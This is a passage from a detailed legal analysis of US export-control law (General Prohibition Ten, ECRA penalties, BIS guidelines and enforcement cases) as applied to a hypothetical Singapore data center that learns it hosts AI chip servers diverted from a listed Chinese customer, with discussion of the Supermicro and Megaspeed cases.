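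The policy dates from March 10, 2026, and covers nearly all corporate crime. Under it, the department will decline to prosecute a company that discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company still has to give up its profits from the offense. A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but does not qualify for a declination will usually get a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*. Under that agreement, prosecutors bring no charges as long as the company keeps to its terms.

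This is more generous than the policy that the department's National Security Division, which handles export cases, had used since 2024. The division offered a presumption of a non-prosecution agreement to companies that disclosed violations, and decided largely at its own discretion whether to decline prosecution. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, doubted the change would matter much in practice, because prosecutors could treat almost any export crime as serious enough to be an aggravating circumstance. The division had publicly resolved only four cases in a decade under its own policies. Two ended in declinations for organizations that were closer to being victims of fraud by their own employees than offenders.

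The division's first declination under the new policy, in June 2026, partly answered that doubt. From 2020 to 2024, two foreign subsidiaries of the German company Bosch sold Huawei more than $70 million of sensors and software without the necessary licenses. The goods were foreign-made but subject to the EAR under a foreign direct product rule. Bosch disclosed the sales to both agencies while still investigating them and later added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute on condition that Bosch give up about $11.4 million in profits, and it counted Bosch's payment to BIS toward most of that sum.

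The Bosch declination is encouraging for a provider in a similar position, because Bosch was an ordinary business making money from a listed Chinese customer and other companies had alerted it to the possible problem before the sales stopped. But Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not willful, and the department wrote that Bosch's compliance staff had been ill-equipped to advise on a complicated rule. A provider that kept diverted chips running after reading the purchase contract would have a much weaker case. The declination also did not protect individuals, and BIS still imposed a penalty of about $36 million.

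### The Singapore company's calendar

The following calendar assumes the company reads the email and its attachments on June 3 and BIS receives the initial notice on June 5.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| June 3 | Shuts down the 128 servers, preserves its records and forbids anyone to remove the hardware. Tells the customer that it has suspended the service under the contract |
| June 4 | Lists the serial numbers, hires an export lawyer and starts moving innocent users to other servers |
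| June 5 | Sends the initial notice and the permission request to BIS. Writes to the Justice Department too if there are signs of willful conduct |
| June 30 | Bills the customer only for hosting before the shutdown |
| July to October | Interviews staff, reviews the past five years and corrects the permission request if the facts turn out to be different |
| Early November | Asks for an extension if it cannot finish in time |
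| December 2 | Delivers the full account, 180 days after BIS received the notice |

JD Supra's *One Policy For All* refers to a 120-day window for disclosing to the Justice Department after an internal whistleblower's report. If one of the company's own employees had reported the diversion on June 3, that window would end on October 1. The company should not wait for that date, because an email from a customer's former employee may not count as an internal report and BIS has no equivalent window.

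Suppose a Malaysian hospital group rents eight of the 128 servers from the customer and uses them to analyze scans. GP10 has no exception for emergencies or for innocent users like the hospital. If the hospital's software and data are on separate storage, the Singapore company can set them up on clean servers within days. If they are on the diverted machines, the company needs permission to switch those machines on and copy the software and data. It should explain the medical need in its request and ask for an urgent answer. The hospital can also file its own request.

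The hosting contract determines how much the shutdown costs. Ideally, it lets the company suspend service immediately on reasonable suspicion of an export violation and keep the servers where they are while it seeks permission. It should also let the company share the customer's information with US authorities and require the customer to pay for storage. Without such terms, the customer could sue for breach of contract. The Singapore company might not be able to rely on US law as an excuse, because English courts, which Singapore courts often follow, have traditionally excused a party when performance is illegal in the place where it happens, which here is Malaysia.

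### Conflicts with foreign law

Section 764.5 has no exception for companies whose home country's laws forbid disclosure. The full account must include the identities and addresses of the people involved, which may be personal data under Singapore or Malaysian privacy law. Under China's Data Security Law, companies need official approval before giving foreign law enforcement agencies data stored in China, and the country's anti-foreign sanctions law may also apply.

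The Singapore company can reduce the conflict by working from records it already holds in Singapore and Malaysia. It should take local advice before interviewing anyone in China or copying files from there. If it has to leave something out, it should tell BIS what is missing and why, since an unexplained gap could look like concealment.

Local law can also require a report or a permit. Singapore's law on the proceeds of crime requires businesses to report property they have reasonable grounds to suspect is connected with serious crime, and a purchase made with false certificates may involve fraud. Malaysia has required its own permit to export high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, and a provider sending servers from Malaysia back to the United States would still need that permit after notifying BIS.

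### Common mistakes

If a customer has already paid for the month, it would be safer for the provider to stop hosting and refund the unused part of the fee, or to hold the money until its lawyers have checked whether it can pay the customer. Letting the customer finish the month would earn the Singapore company about $900,000 between June 3 and June 30 and perhaps avoid a lawsuit. But the company would also host the chips for nearly four more weeks while knowing they were diverted, and its own invoice would document this.

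GP10 forbids removing or transporting the servers, even to a more secure site. Taking them from Malaysia to Singapore would also be a reexport and could require a license as well. The company can get much the same security by changing the locks and disabling the customer's access cards.

The company should also be careful about what it tells the customer, who will notice within minutes that the servers are off. It should not lie about the reason, but it can simply say that it has suspended the service for legal reasons. If it forwards the former finance director's email or says it is about to contact BIS, the customer could delete records, pressure the director or try to collect the hardware. If the company has also reported the matter to the Singapore authorities, warning the customer could itself be an offense under Singapore law.

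## Civil and criminal penalties and how they are calculated

Suppose the Singapore company does not shut the servers down on June 3. Its managers read the former finance director's email and the purchase contract, decide the customer is too valuable to lose, and host the 128 servers for four more months, collecting another $4 million. What the government can prove about the managers' state of mind will largely determine how much the company might have to pay and whether anyone could go to prison.

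### Three levels of fault

Most civil export violations require no knowledge. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled that, under the statute that preceded ECRA, the government could impose civil penalties without proving knowledge.

BIS must prove knowledge to establish a GP10 violation, and a crime also requires willfulness. ECRA's penalties section (*Penalties*, U.S. Code) makes it a crime to "willfully" commit any of the unlawful acts it lists. One of those acts is ECRA's own version of GP10, so willfully hosting diverted chips can be a crime.

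GP10 requires knowledge of the violation attached to the chips, which is usually someone else's, while willfulness concerns the defendant's own conduct. An engineer might know that smugglers bought the servers but honestly believe that only the smugglers broke the law. That engineer has the knowledge GP10 requires but has not acted willfully. A prosecutor must also prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than BIS must meet.

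### Willfulness in criminal cases

The leading case on willfulness is *Bryan v. United States* (1998), in which the defendant had other people buy pistols for him and resold them without a federal dealer's license. He had promised those buyers that he would file off the serial numbers, which suggested that he knew he was breaking the law, but prosecutors had no evidence that he knew about the licensing rule. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that a person generally acts willfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they do not know which law forbids it.

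In a few fields, the Court has also required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew of the specific legal duty. It did so in *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, and *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), in which a gambler split up cash payments to avoid bank reports. The Court explained in *Bryan* that those laws were so technical that they could catch people doing apparently innocent things.

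A host could reasonably argue that GP10 belongs in that group, because running a customer's servers is an ordinary business and few people would guess that it could be a crime. But appeals courts have rejected similar arguments. In *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), an Iran sanctions case, the court held that the defendant had to know his conduct was unlawful but did not have to know about the licensing requirement. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), a professor who had shared military drone research with foreign students lost an appeal on much the same point. Neither case involved ECRA, but ECRA uses the same word, "willfully", and a trial judge would probably follow them.

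The Singapore company's managers could therefore be guilty without ever having heard of GP10. A prosecutor would look for evidence that they knew they were doing something illegal, such as a warning from their lawyer or an instruction to delete the email. If a lawyer who knew all the facts had advised them that GP10 did not cover hosting, and they believed it, they would have a good defense to the criminal charge even if the lawyer was wrong. They could still be liable in a civil case, because GP10 does not require the host to know that its own services are unlawful.

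Conscious avoidance also has less effect in a criminal case. BIS, and perhaps a criminal court, could treat the manager who told staff not to ask about the anonymous email as knowing of the diversion. But a prosecutor would still have to prove the manager knew hosting the servers was unlawful. A jury might infer this from the instruction, since people rarely avoid facts they think are harmless, or it might conclude that the manager was only trying to avoid an awkward conversation with a customer.

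### The maximum fines and prison terms

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is greater for any transaction worth more than $187,237. ECRA set the fixed amount at $300,000 in 2018, and the government normally raises it every year for inflation. The current amount, listed in the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, took effect in January 2025. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 inflation figure.

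ECRA allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A general federal sentencing law lets a court impose a fine of up to twice the gain from the offense, even if that exceeds $1 million. If a court counted all $4 million in fees as gain, it could fine the Singapore company up to $8 million.

A convicted person also forfeits any of their property that they used to commit or facilitate the violation, along with the gross proceeds and any items exported unlawfully. For the Singapore company, the gross proceeds could be the full $4 million, with no deduction for electricity or wages. The court might also take the cooling and power equipment that kept the servers running. Convicting the company alone would not allow the court to take the servers, because the customer owns them.

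David Peters, who leads export enforcement at BIS, has argued that ECRA's fines are too low to deter violations, contrasting them with the maximum of about $1.2 million per violation for unlawful arms exports (Free Press Journal, *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*). Bills in both houses of Congress would raise ECRA's fixed amount to $1.2 million and the alternative to four times the transaction value. Congressman Keith Self's office announced the House bill in November 2025 (*Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*), and a Senate version went to committee on June 24, 2026 (BillTrack50, *US S4883*). Neither appears to have become law as of early December 2026.

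### Denial orders and the Entity List

For a data center company, losing access to American technology can be worse than a fine. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a person from taking any part in transactions subject to the EAR, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Other businesses may not take part in an export transaction with that person either. Under a full denial order, the Singapore company could not buy new Nvidia chips and would struggle to get its existing ones repaired. BIS can also issue a narrower order, such as one covering only advanced chips, or suspend an order while the company meets certain conditions.

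The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a temporary denial order before it finishes a case, and without hearing from the company first, to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it more than once, for up to a year at a time if the violations appear to be repeated or continuing. A company can appeal, but the order stays in force during the appeal. A host still running diverted servers is an obvious candidate for such an order, because every day of service may be another violation.

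BIS can deny a convicted person's export privileges for up to ten years from the date of conviction. It can extend the denial to related companies, so the Singapore company's owners could not avoid it simply by moving the business to a sister company.

BIS can also add a foreign company to the Entity List. Listing is not formally a penalty and does not require proof of a violation. A committee of officials from several departments needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Two senators introduced a bill in June 2026 that would speed up these decisions, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List* (2026).

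### The BIS penalty guidelines

Penalties can be lower than the statutory maximum. In settlements, which resolve many of its cases, BIS follows its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (supplement no. 1 to part 766 of the EAR).

The enforcement office first decides whether a fine is appropriate. It often closes isolated cases of carelessness with no action or a warning letter. For violations that deserve more than a warning but did no serious harm to national security, instead of fining the company, it can suspend a denial order on condition that the company trains its staff and improves its compliance.

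If a fine is appropriate, the director of the office decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The decision depends mainly on how willful or reckless the company was, how much its managers knew about the conduct, and how much the conduct harmed the purposes of export control. The director then sets a base penalty, which depends on that decision and on whether the company made a voluntary self-disclosure.

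| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the violation | Up to half the transaction value | Up to half the statutory maximum |
| Company did not disclose it | Up to the full transaction value | Up to the statutory maximum |

For ordinary cases, these figures are much higher than they used to be. Before September 2024, the guidelines capped the base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious violation at $125,000, however large the transaction.

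The office then raises or lowers the base penalty. Aggravating factors include concealment, a pattern of violations, the involvement of senior managers and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation. Mitigating factors include stopping the conduct immediately, fixing its causes and cooperating exceptionally. BIS also gives credit if it would probably have granted a license, but this is unlikely to help a company that serviced H100s for a purchaser on the Entity List. Other factors, such as the company's size, experience and compliance program, can count either way. The guidelines don't assign percentages to any of these factors, so a company cannot calculate its discount in advance.

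Awareness of the conduct is an aggravating factor, and a GP10 violation requires knowledge, so a provider accused of one starts at a disadvantage. The provider could object that BIS should not use the same knowledge both to establish the violation and to treat it as egregious. The guidelines do not rule out this double counting, but they focus on managers' awareness, so a provider has a better case if only a junior employee knew.

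BIS also treats "reason to know" as an aggravating factor, asking whether a company should have discovered the conduct through reasonable due diligence. This resembles the broader test of knowledge that BIS failed to adopt in 2006, but the guidelines expressly leave the EAR's definition of knowledge unchanged. BIS can therefore increase a penalty because a company failed to investigate, but the guidelines do not make it easier to prove that the company had knowledge.

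### Calculating the Singapore company's exposure

The base penalty depends heavily on the transaction value. The Singapore company received $4 million for its four months of hosting, but the servers are worth $32 million. The table treats the four months as one violation.

| Type of case | Base penalty using $4 million in fees | Base penalty using $32 million in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | Up to $2 million | Up to $16 million |
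| Not egregious, not disclosed | Up to $4 million | Up to $32 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | Up to $4 million | Up to $32 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to $8 million | Up to $64 million |

The guidelines favor using the company's hosting fees as the transaction value. They define transaction value as the dollar value of the transaction as shown by commercial invoices and similar documents, and the company invoiced $1 million a month for hosting. BIS turns to the market value of the items or the economic benefit to the violator only where the transaction value is "not otherwise ascertainable." BIS also says that the transaction value for a lease of US-origin items will generally be the value of the lease. This rule does not apply directly, because the Singapore company is not leasing out the servers and chips made in Taiwan may not be of US origin. It still suggests that BIS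 should value a temporary service by its price rather than by the price of the equipment.

BIS's best argument for $32 million is that the fees understate the harm, since the host let a listed Chinese company use $32 million of controlled hardware. But the guidelines already account for harm when BIS decides whether a case is egregious, so it would be odd to count it again in the transaction value. The hardware figure makes more sense for a dealer who knowingly bought the servers for $32 million and would have an invoice for that amount. It also makes more sense for a company that owned diverted servers and used them for its own research. That company would have no hosting invoice, so BIS could look to the servers' market value.

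BIS would probably call this case egregious, because the managers read the contract and chose to continue. The base penalty would then be up to $8 million, or up to $4 million if the company disclosed the violation before the government learned of it. The lower figure is about what the company earned by continuing. If BIS found the case non-egregious, a company that disclosed could keep at least half of the fees after paying the penalty, unless the adjustments raised the fine. The bills in Congress would double the figures for egregious cases but would not affect those for non-egregious cases, which do not depend on the statutory maximum.

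The guidelines do not bind BIS if the company refuses to settle. BIS warns that penalties are usually higher once litigation begins, and it could ask the judge for an amount based on the hardware. ECRA refers to twice the value of "the transaction that is the basis of the violation", and the company could argue that this transaction was the hosting.

### How BIS may count the charges

Because the maximum penalty applies to each violation, the number of charges can affect the total penalty as much as the transaction value does. Neither ECRA nor the guidelines explain how to count violations when a service runs continuously for four months.

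Charging each month of service as a separate violation doesn't change the total maximum penalty if BIS bases it on the fees. Each month's fees are $1 million, so the maximum is $2 million per month and $8 million for four months, the same as for a single charge covering all four. If BIS uses the value of the hardware instead, each monthly charge would have a maximum of $64 million, for a total of $256 million, because the same servers would be counted four times.

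Dividing the conduct into more charges raises the total maximum even if BIS bases the transaction value on the fees, because the fixed amount applies to each charge. The company earned $31,250 from each server over the four months. Twice that is $62,500, which is less than $374,474, so the fixed amount would apply. With one charge per server, the maximum would be 128 × $374,474, or about $47.9 million. With one charge per server per month, there would be 512 charges and a maximum of about $191.7 million.

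These larger totals are unlikely in a settlement. BIS says that if a case settles before it files charges with an administrative law judge, it will generally charge only the most serious violation per transaction. A single hosting contract with monthly invoices looks like one transaction or four, not 512. But if settlement talks fail, BIS reserves the right to bring every available charge, which gives it considerable leverage.

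BIS would have a harder time justifying one charge per day. Congress provided for daily penalties for late filings under the law on foreign trade statistics, but ECRA refers only to "each violation". BIS could reply that each day of hosting is a new act of storing and using the servers, but the company could argue that its monthly invoices are the more natural unit.

### Aiding, causing and conspiracy

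GP10 is the most natural charge against a host that learned of a diversion after it happened, but BIS and prosecutors can bring other charges. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* lists several of them separately from section 764.2(e), which closely parallels GP10.

Suppose the customer orders 20 more servers in August through the same false purchaser, and the Singapore company signs an attestation to the exporter that the customer will be the end user. BIS could charge the company with causing or aiding a new unlicensed export, and with making a false statement. Section 764.2(b), which covers causing and aiding, contains no express knowledge requirement, so BIS could argue that a host that signed an inaccurate attestation in good faith still caused a violation. That argument is more convincing for "cause" than for "aid" or "abet", which in ordinary legal usage imply that the person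 meant to help.

In a criminal case, the Supreme Court requires an aider to know about the crime in advance and intend to help it succeed (*Rosemond v. United States*, 2014). ECRA puts "willfully" before "commits", "attempts" and "conspires" but not before "aids and abets", so a prosecutor might argue that an aider needs a lower level of fault. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would make helping with a crime easier to prove than committing it.

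Conspiracy requires an agreement. If the managers and the customer agree to replace the customer's name on the invoices and keep the servers running, they may have conspired to violate GP10, and a prosecutor does not have to show that the plan worked. ECRA's conspiracy offense carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with five under the general federal conspiracy law. Changing the invoices could also support a separate charge of acting with intent to evade the EAR.

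### Time limits

ECRA sets no time limit for bringing a case, so the general federal limit of five years normally applies to both civil penalties and crimes. In 2024, Congress extended the limit to ten years for violations of the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions, according to the U.S. Code, but it did not change ECRA. A prosecutor who needs evidence from another country can ask a court to suspend the time limit for up to three years.

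For GP10, the limitations period runs from the host's own act, not from the original diversion. If someone smuggled a server into China in 2020, it may now be too late to charge the smuggler. But a technician who repairs the server in December 2026, knowing it was smuggled, commits a new violation, and BIS can normally bring a case until December 2031.

Foreign companies may get less protection from the five-year limit on civil penalty cases, because it applies only if the offender or the property is "found within the United States" during those five years. In *SEC v. Straub* (2013), a federal trial court held that the period had not expired for three Hungarian executives who had stayed outside the country. A hosting company in Singapore with no American office could also be unable to rely on the limit.

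BIS sometimes asks a company to agree to pause the statute of limitations while it investigates. Agreeing can count as cooperation, and BIS says it will not treat a refusal as an aggravating factor.

### Reach over foreign providers

*Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) notes that a company can come under American export controls without having an American factory, employees or exports. BIS would consider GP10 binding on the Singapore company.

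A foreign hosting company could object to prosecution on two grounds. First, courts presume that US statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The Export Control Reform Act largely meets that test, because it regulates reexports and transfers within foreign countries, which can only happen abroad. Its version of General Prohibition Ten also covers any item "otherwise subject to" the EAR. Second, the company could argue that it is unfair to prosecute someone with no real connection to the United States, and some appeals courts require such a connection in criminal cases. Prosecutors would point to the American technology in the chips and the threat to US security. That would probably be enough for a company that knew it was servicing smuggled Nvidia servers, but no court appears to have decided the question for a foreign host that took no part in the export.

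Enforcing a penalty abroad is harder. Singapore courts, like English ones, generally refuse to enforce another country's penal laws, so BIS could not simply collect its fine there. A criminal case would have to wait until the managers traveled to the United States or were extradited. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

Ignoring BIS would still be a poor strategy. If a company does not answer formal charges within 30 days, BIS can ask the judge to accept its allegations as true. For up to two years, BIS can also require a company to pay its fine before receiving any export license. A provider that needs American chips would have to weigh an $8 million fine against losing its suppliers.

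## How the prohibition has been enforced

BIS does not appear to have brought a public case under GP10, or under the parallel provision in section 764.2(e), against a company for hosting, renting out or maintaining AI chips. It has used section 764.2(e) for years, but mostly against companies that took part in an unlawful shipment. The Justice Department has charged a growing number of people with smuggling AI chips to China, but it does not appear to have charged a data center operator for running smuggled chips.

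The public record is incomplete because BIS publishes its settlement orders, but generally not its warning letters, its decisions to take no action or the permissions it grants under section 764.5(g). If a host disclosed a diversion in 2025 and got a warning letter, there would probably be no public record of it.

### Cases under section 764.2(e)

ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, probably received the largest penalty in any case that included section 764.2(e) charges when it settled 380 alleged violations with BIS in 2017. Of these, 283 were for acting with knowledge of a violation in connection with unlicensed shipments of telecommunications equipment to North Korea. BIS had unusually direct evidence in internal ZTE documents, which it had published a year earlier. The documents discussed the risks US export law posed in five embargoed countries, including North Korea, and described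 how to use other companies to hide shipments.

ZTE agreed to pay BIS $661 million, of which BIS suspended $300 million, and paid further penalties to other agencies. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it. BIS activated the order in April 2018, after concluding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved. Within weeks, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion.

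The Nordic Maritime case concerned survey equipment in Iranian waters. It is closer to a host's situation because the section 764.2(e) charge was partly about using the equipment. In April 2017, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought three charges against the company and separately accused a man named Innhaug of causing, aiding or abetting the unlawful reexport. An administrative law judge recommended a penalty of $31,425,760. BIS (2020) upheld the findings of liability and imposed a 15-year denial order, but sent the recommended penalty back because it found the judge's analysis incomplete. Such reasoned decisions on liability are rare because most companies settle.

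Smaller cases have depended on what a company learned from others. Unisol settled five section 764.2(e) charges for $250,000 after selling thermal cameras that another company had warned it about. AOS, the chip company whose goods ended up with Huawei, agreed to pay $4.25 million. BIS's description of what AOS knew closely follows the wording of section 764.2(e).

All four companies sold, shipped or used the goods as part of the unlawful trade. The fictional Singapore company, by contrast, would have learned about someone else's violation and carried on with its ordinary work.

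BIS has gone furthest toward penalizing continued use in its orders against Russian airlines. In April 2022, a few weeks after publishing its list of aircraft, it issued temporary denial orders against Aeroflot, Azur Air and UTair, and later against other carriers. BIS objected to the airlines' domestic flights as well as the international flights that had broken the rules. That supports applying GP10 to a server that never moves again after an unlawful export. But the airlines had made the unlawful flights themselves, and BIS can issue a temporary order without proving a past violation in a full hearing.

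The US government can also seize the goods themselves. In 2022 Argentina grounded a Boeing 747 that a Venezuelan cargo airline had acquired from Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under a BIS denial order. BIS issued a temporary denial order against the Venezuelan airline, and the Justice Department went to court to have the aircraft forfeited. The United States took possession of it in February 2024. A lender with diverted servers as collateral could lose them in the same way, even if it was never charged, though the US government would need help from the country where the servers were.

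### Service providers and the charge of aiding

BIS has penalized service providers for other people's exports, but usually under a charge other than General Prohibition Ten. In 2018 FedEx agreed to pay $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations involving packages it carried for customers to an aircraft parts company in France and a nuclear research institute in Pakistan. BIS charged FedEx under section 764.2(b), which covers causing, aiding and abetting, so BIS did not have to show that FedEx knew the exports were unlawful.

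FedEx later sued the Commerce Department, arguing that nobody can aid or abet a violation without knowing about it. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in *FedEx v. Department of Commerce* (2022), but it applied a standard very lenient to the department, under which FedEx could win only if the department had plainly exceeded its powers. A company contesting an actual penalty might therefore still argue that aiding requires knowledge, but it would be arguing against an appeals court's view that BIS's reading was reasonable.

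The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses the charge against individuals. In a settlement order, it found that Luis Fernando Gracia had committed one violation of section 764.2(b) by causing, aiding or abetting an attempted export of rifle scopes to Mexico without a license. Gracia admitted the conduct and had told BIS that the scopes were for sale to Mexican retailers and distributors.

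Section 764.2(e) is often the only realistic charge against a provider that first becomes involved after the export is complete, and it requires BIS to prove knowledge.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors in the AI chip cases have concentrated on buyers, brokers and shippers. In Operation Gatekeeper, which involved chips relabeled in US warehouses, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Dallas Express' *Houston man pleads guilty in 160M Nvidia AI chip smuggling ring* reports that Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China and that the authorities seized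 over $50 million in hardware and cash. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison.

The other two defendants were Benlin Yuan, the chief executive of an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, the owner of a technology company in New York, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ shutdown of major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods. Both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

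Yuan is the defendant who most resembles a service provider. Prosecutors allege that he recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and that he agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. Inspecting diverted chips is arguably servicing them, so prosecutors might have been able to charge him under ECRA's version of GP10. They charged a conspiracy instead, which lets them present the inspections as part of a plan to export the chips. They did not accuse Yuan of hosting or operating the hardware.

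In two smaller cases, prosecutors also focused on how the chips left the United States and did not charge whoever ran them afterwards. In August 2025 they charged the two people behind ALX Solutions with violating ECRA. That November they charged four people in the Janford Realtor case with violating ECRA, smuggling and money laundering. Two shipments in the Janford case allegedly delivered 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China. Investigators stopped two others, which contained ten computers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

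### The case over Supermicro servers

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. On December 8 they added Shuwei Shao, the owner of a Chinese electronics company. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Liaw, Chang and Shao of diverting more than $2.5 billion of servers to China. Each faces three charges, for conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

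Prosecutors allege that the defendants hid the Chinese buyers behind other companies. They also allege that the group used "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, to pass inspections after the real machines had gone to China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). A data center that counts its customer's servers without switching them on or reading their serial numbers would not detect the replicas. GP10 would not obviously prohibit the data center from storing a replica, because the replica is not the diverted item. But if the data center knew why the replicas were there, it could face charges of aiding the scheme or concealing facts from US officials.

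Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says that "three rogue individuals" got around its compliance process.

Taiwan separately indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that concealed server exports to China. They included a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees in Taiwan, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over another 917 servers.

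Singapore has come closest to charging people who worked for a computing provider. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Press reports identified two of them as executives of a local cloud company. But the charges were under Singapore law and concerned how the men obtained the servers, so the case did not test whether a provider may run diverted hardware.

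### What US officials allege about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is the closest example of a computing provider under investigation for diversion. Neither US nor Singapore authorities had charged it with a crime by December 8, 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
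| February 2025 | Supermicro blocks Megaspeed as a customer |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US and Singapore officials inspect Megaspeed's site and interview its chief executive |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
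| November 17, 2026 | The two departments publish a joint statement on the investigation |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS announces that it is adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |
| December 8, 2026 | Prosecutors announce charges against Shao and describe Megaspeed's alleged role |

The December indictment contains the most specific allegations, which are that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes diversions "Including on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". The US attorney in Manhattan said that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military.

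Some of the alleged messages would be strong evidence of what Liaw, Sun and Shao knew, if they are genuine. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the server maker's compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July 2025, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 more. To charge Megaspeed, prosecutors would have to connect the three men's knowledge to people acting for the company.

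Megaspeed says that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business", has procedures for complying with US export controls, and cooperated with US inspections. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently check its export compliance. A complete count by serial number could show whether chips that Megaspeed bought are missing. It would be less useful for servers that another company ordered on Megaspeed's behalf, because those might never have appeared in its inventory.

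Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. After the indictment, Nvidia said it was cooperating with the US government. It had already delayed its quarterly financial report while it examined possible export control violations.

### What the Entity List decision means for Megaspeed's suppliers

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It did not find that Megaspeed had diverted anything. The seven companies, which are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, now need a license for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a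 subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

Suppose a Malaysian data center houses 500 of Megaspeed's servers. The listing is a serious red flag, but it does not by itself mean that GP10 forbids the data center to keep the servers running, because GP10 requires a violation connected with those servers and BIS has announced only a risk. The data center should compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and find out which companies ordered the servers. If 40 of them came through one of Shao's companies, the data center would have good reason to suspect that someone lied to the manufacturer about them, even though the alleged scheme mainly involved servers that went to China.

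The listing also creates a new way to violate the rules. If the data center gives Megaspeed a replacement chip from its own stock, that is probably an in-country transfer to a listed company and requires a license. Tightening a loose cable on a lawfully exported server would probably remain lawful because no item is transferred. A maintenance contract that covers both labor and parts therefore needs to separate the two.

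Evidence that Megaspeed rented lawfully held chips to Chinese customers before November 19, 2026, would not by itself show that it violated the EAR. The December allegations are more serious for the company because they concern servers that went to China.

### What Singapore has done

Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singapore law, under which a breach of US export rules is not automatically an offense. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24, 2026, that the investigation was continuing and that Singapore was talking to the US authorities. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore had also investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and released her because it found no basis for prosecution.

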